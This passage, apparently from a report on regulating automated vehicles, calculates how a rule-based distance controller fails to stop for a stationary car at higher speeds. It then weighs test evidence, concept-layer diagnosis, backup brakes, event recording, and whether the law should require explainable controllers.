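An assessor can work out the consequences without running a test. While the car is closing at 5 m/s or more, braking rises in a straight line from 0 at a distance of 57 metres to 3 m/s² at 17 metres, and then stays there. The square of the speed falls by twice the braking added up over the distance:

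*v*² at impact = *v*² on approach − 2 × (1.5 × 40 + 3 × 17) = *v*² on approach − 222,

with speeds in m/s. This gives the following results:

| Speed on approach (km/h) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 50 | Stops about 4 metres short |
| 60 | Hits the stopped car at 27 km/h |
| 80 | Hits it at 59 km/h |
| 100 | Hits it at 84 km/h |

The distance controller's rules stop the car in time only from speeds below about 53 km/h. A separate emergency brake might prevent the crash, but the controller itself would be unacceptable on a fast road. The fault is in the cell the driving instructor objected to earlier. Changing it to −0.5, as she suggested, would help a little, but no single number is right both for a stopped car 60 metres away and for one 200 metres away. The controller needs another input, such as the deceleration required to avoid a collision.

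The coverage check would be more useful for the basic fuzzy controller that Shaout and colleagues tested, because it would show that the rules apparently do not cover a car travelling at exactly its set speed. An assessor could then test that case on a track.

Neither check shows whether the radar will report the stopped car. Some ACC radars filter out stationary objects because signs and bridges return similar echoes. The manufacturer needs test results to show that this radar doesn't, as it would with a neural planner.

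Test results would also be the main evidence about the planner's braking. If it avoided the stopped car in 300 independent trials without a collision, an assessor could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such trials. That figure applies only to the mix of speeds, vehicles and weather in the trials. If a few trials ended in late braking, the assessor could not work out from their number what they had in common.

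In a planner with a concept layer like CW-Net's, concept readings could help narrow down the cause. If the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" stayed low until the last moment, the planner probably detected the situation too late. If the value rose early but the car still didn't brake, the fault probably lay in how the planner generated or scored its paths. To confirm the diagnosis, an engineer would need to raise the value artificially and check whether the car braked sooner.

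For a small neural distance controller, reachability analysis could replace the table above. For a large planner that uses camera images, the manufacturer could instead verify a simple backup brake and argue that it will stop the car when the planner doesn't. The EU regulation explicitly allows backup systems as part of a safety design.

### Should approval depend on explainability?

Current rules require explanations of the system and of the safety argument, but they do not require an explainable controller. Some European legal scholars want the law to make explainability a condition for automated vehicles rather than leave it to manufacturers as a technical option, because it affects who is responsible after an accident. The World Economic Forum (2026) similarly writes, in an article on trust in automotive AI, that "explainability is becoming a safety requirement", which overstates current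 law. It argues that engineers could predict how mechanical systems would fail, whereas even experts cannot fully anticipate what learned systems will do.

The opposing position is that a controller should be judged by its measured safety, whatever its design. The governments that negotiated the UN rules come closest to this position, since they set a level of safety and let manufacturers choose how to reach it. *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes this as a move from prescriptive rules to an outcomes-based model. A strict explainability requirement could keep a neural planner off the road even if the planner caused fewer deaths than every readable alternative. The nine-rule controller also supports this position, because it drives into a stopped car even though people can read it completely.

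Nobody can measure the most important outcome, the rate of deaths, before approval. The EU regulation suggests one death in ten million hours of operation as a possible target. To be 95% confident of meeting it from driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a hundred vehicles 34 years of driving day and night. Approval therefore has to depend partly on arguments about why the system will behave safely in untested situations, and those arguments are stronger when people can inspect the controller. The UN rules address the remaining uncertainty by requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles on public roads after approval.

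A legal duty to explain would not by itself ensure that explanations are correct. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* concludes that current explanation methods do not fully meet legal needs, especially the need to show that an explanation is correct. If the law required only a sentence or a heat map, a manufacturer could comply with one that misstates why the car braked. A useful requirement would also make the manufacturer remove the stated cause in a simulation and show that the car no longer brakes.

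For accident investigation, better records might help more than a general duty to explain. Storing the nine-rule controller's two inputs ten times a second for 30 seconds takes 600 numbers, and an investigator could use them to work out which rules were active. An investigator with the stored sensor data and the exact software version could also rerun a neural planner and change parts of the scene to see what the planner reacted to. The sensor data would need far more storage, and the current EU list of recorded data does not include it.

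UN guidance could influence what authorities accept in practice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the new rules and decide what counts as evidence. The drafters planned to submit a revised version in September 2026. If the final text allows test statistics alone as evidence of safe decisions, manufacturers will have little regulatory reason to build readable controllers. If it also calls for evidence of why the car brakes, a rule table or a tested concept layer will be more useful.
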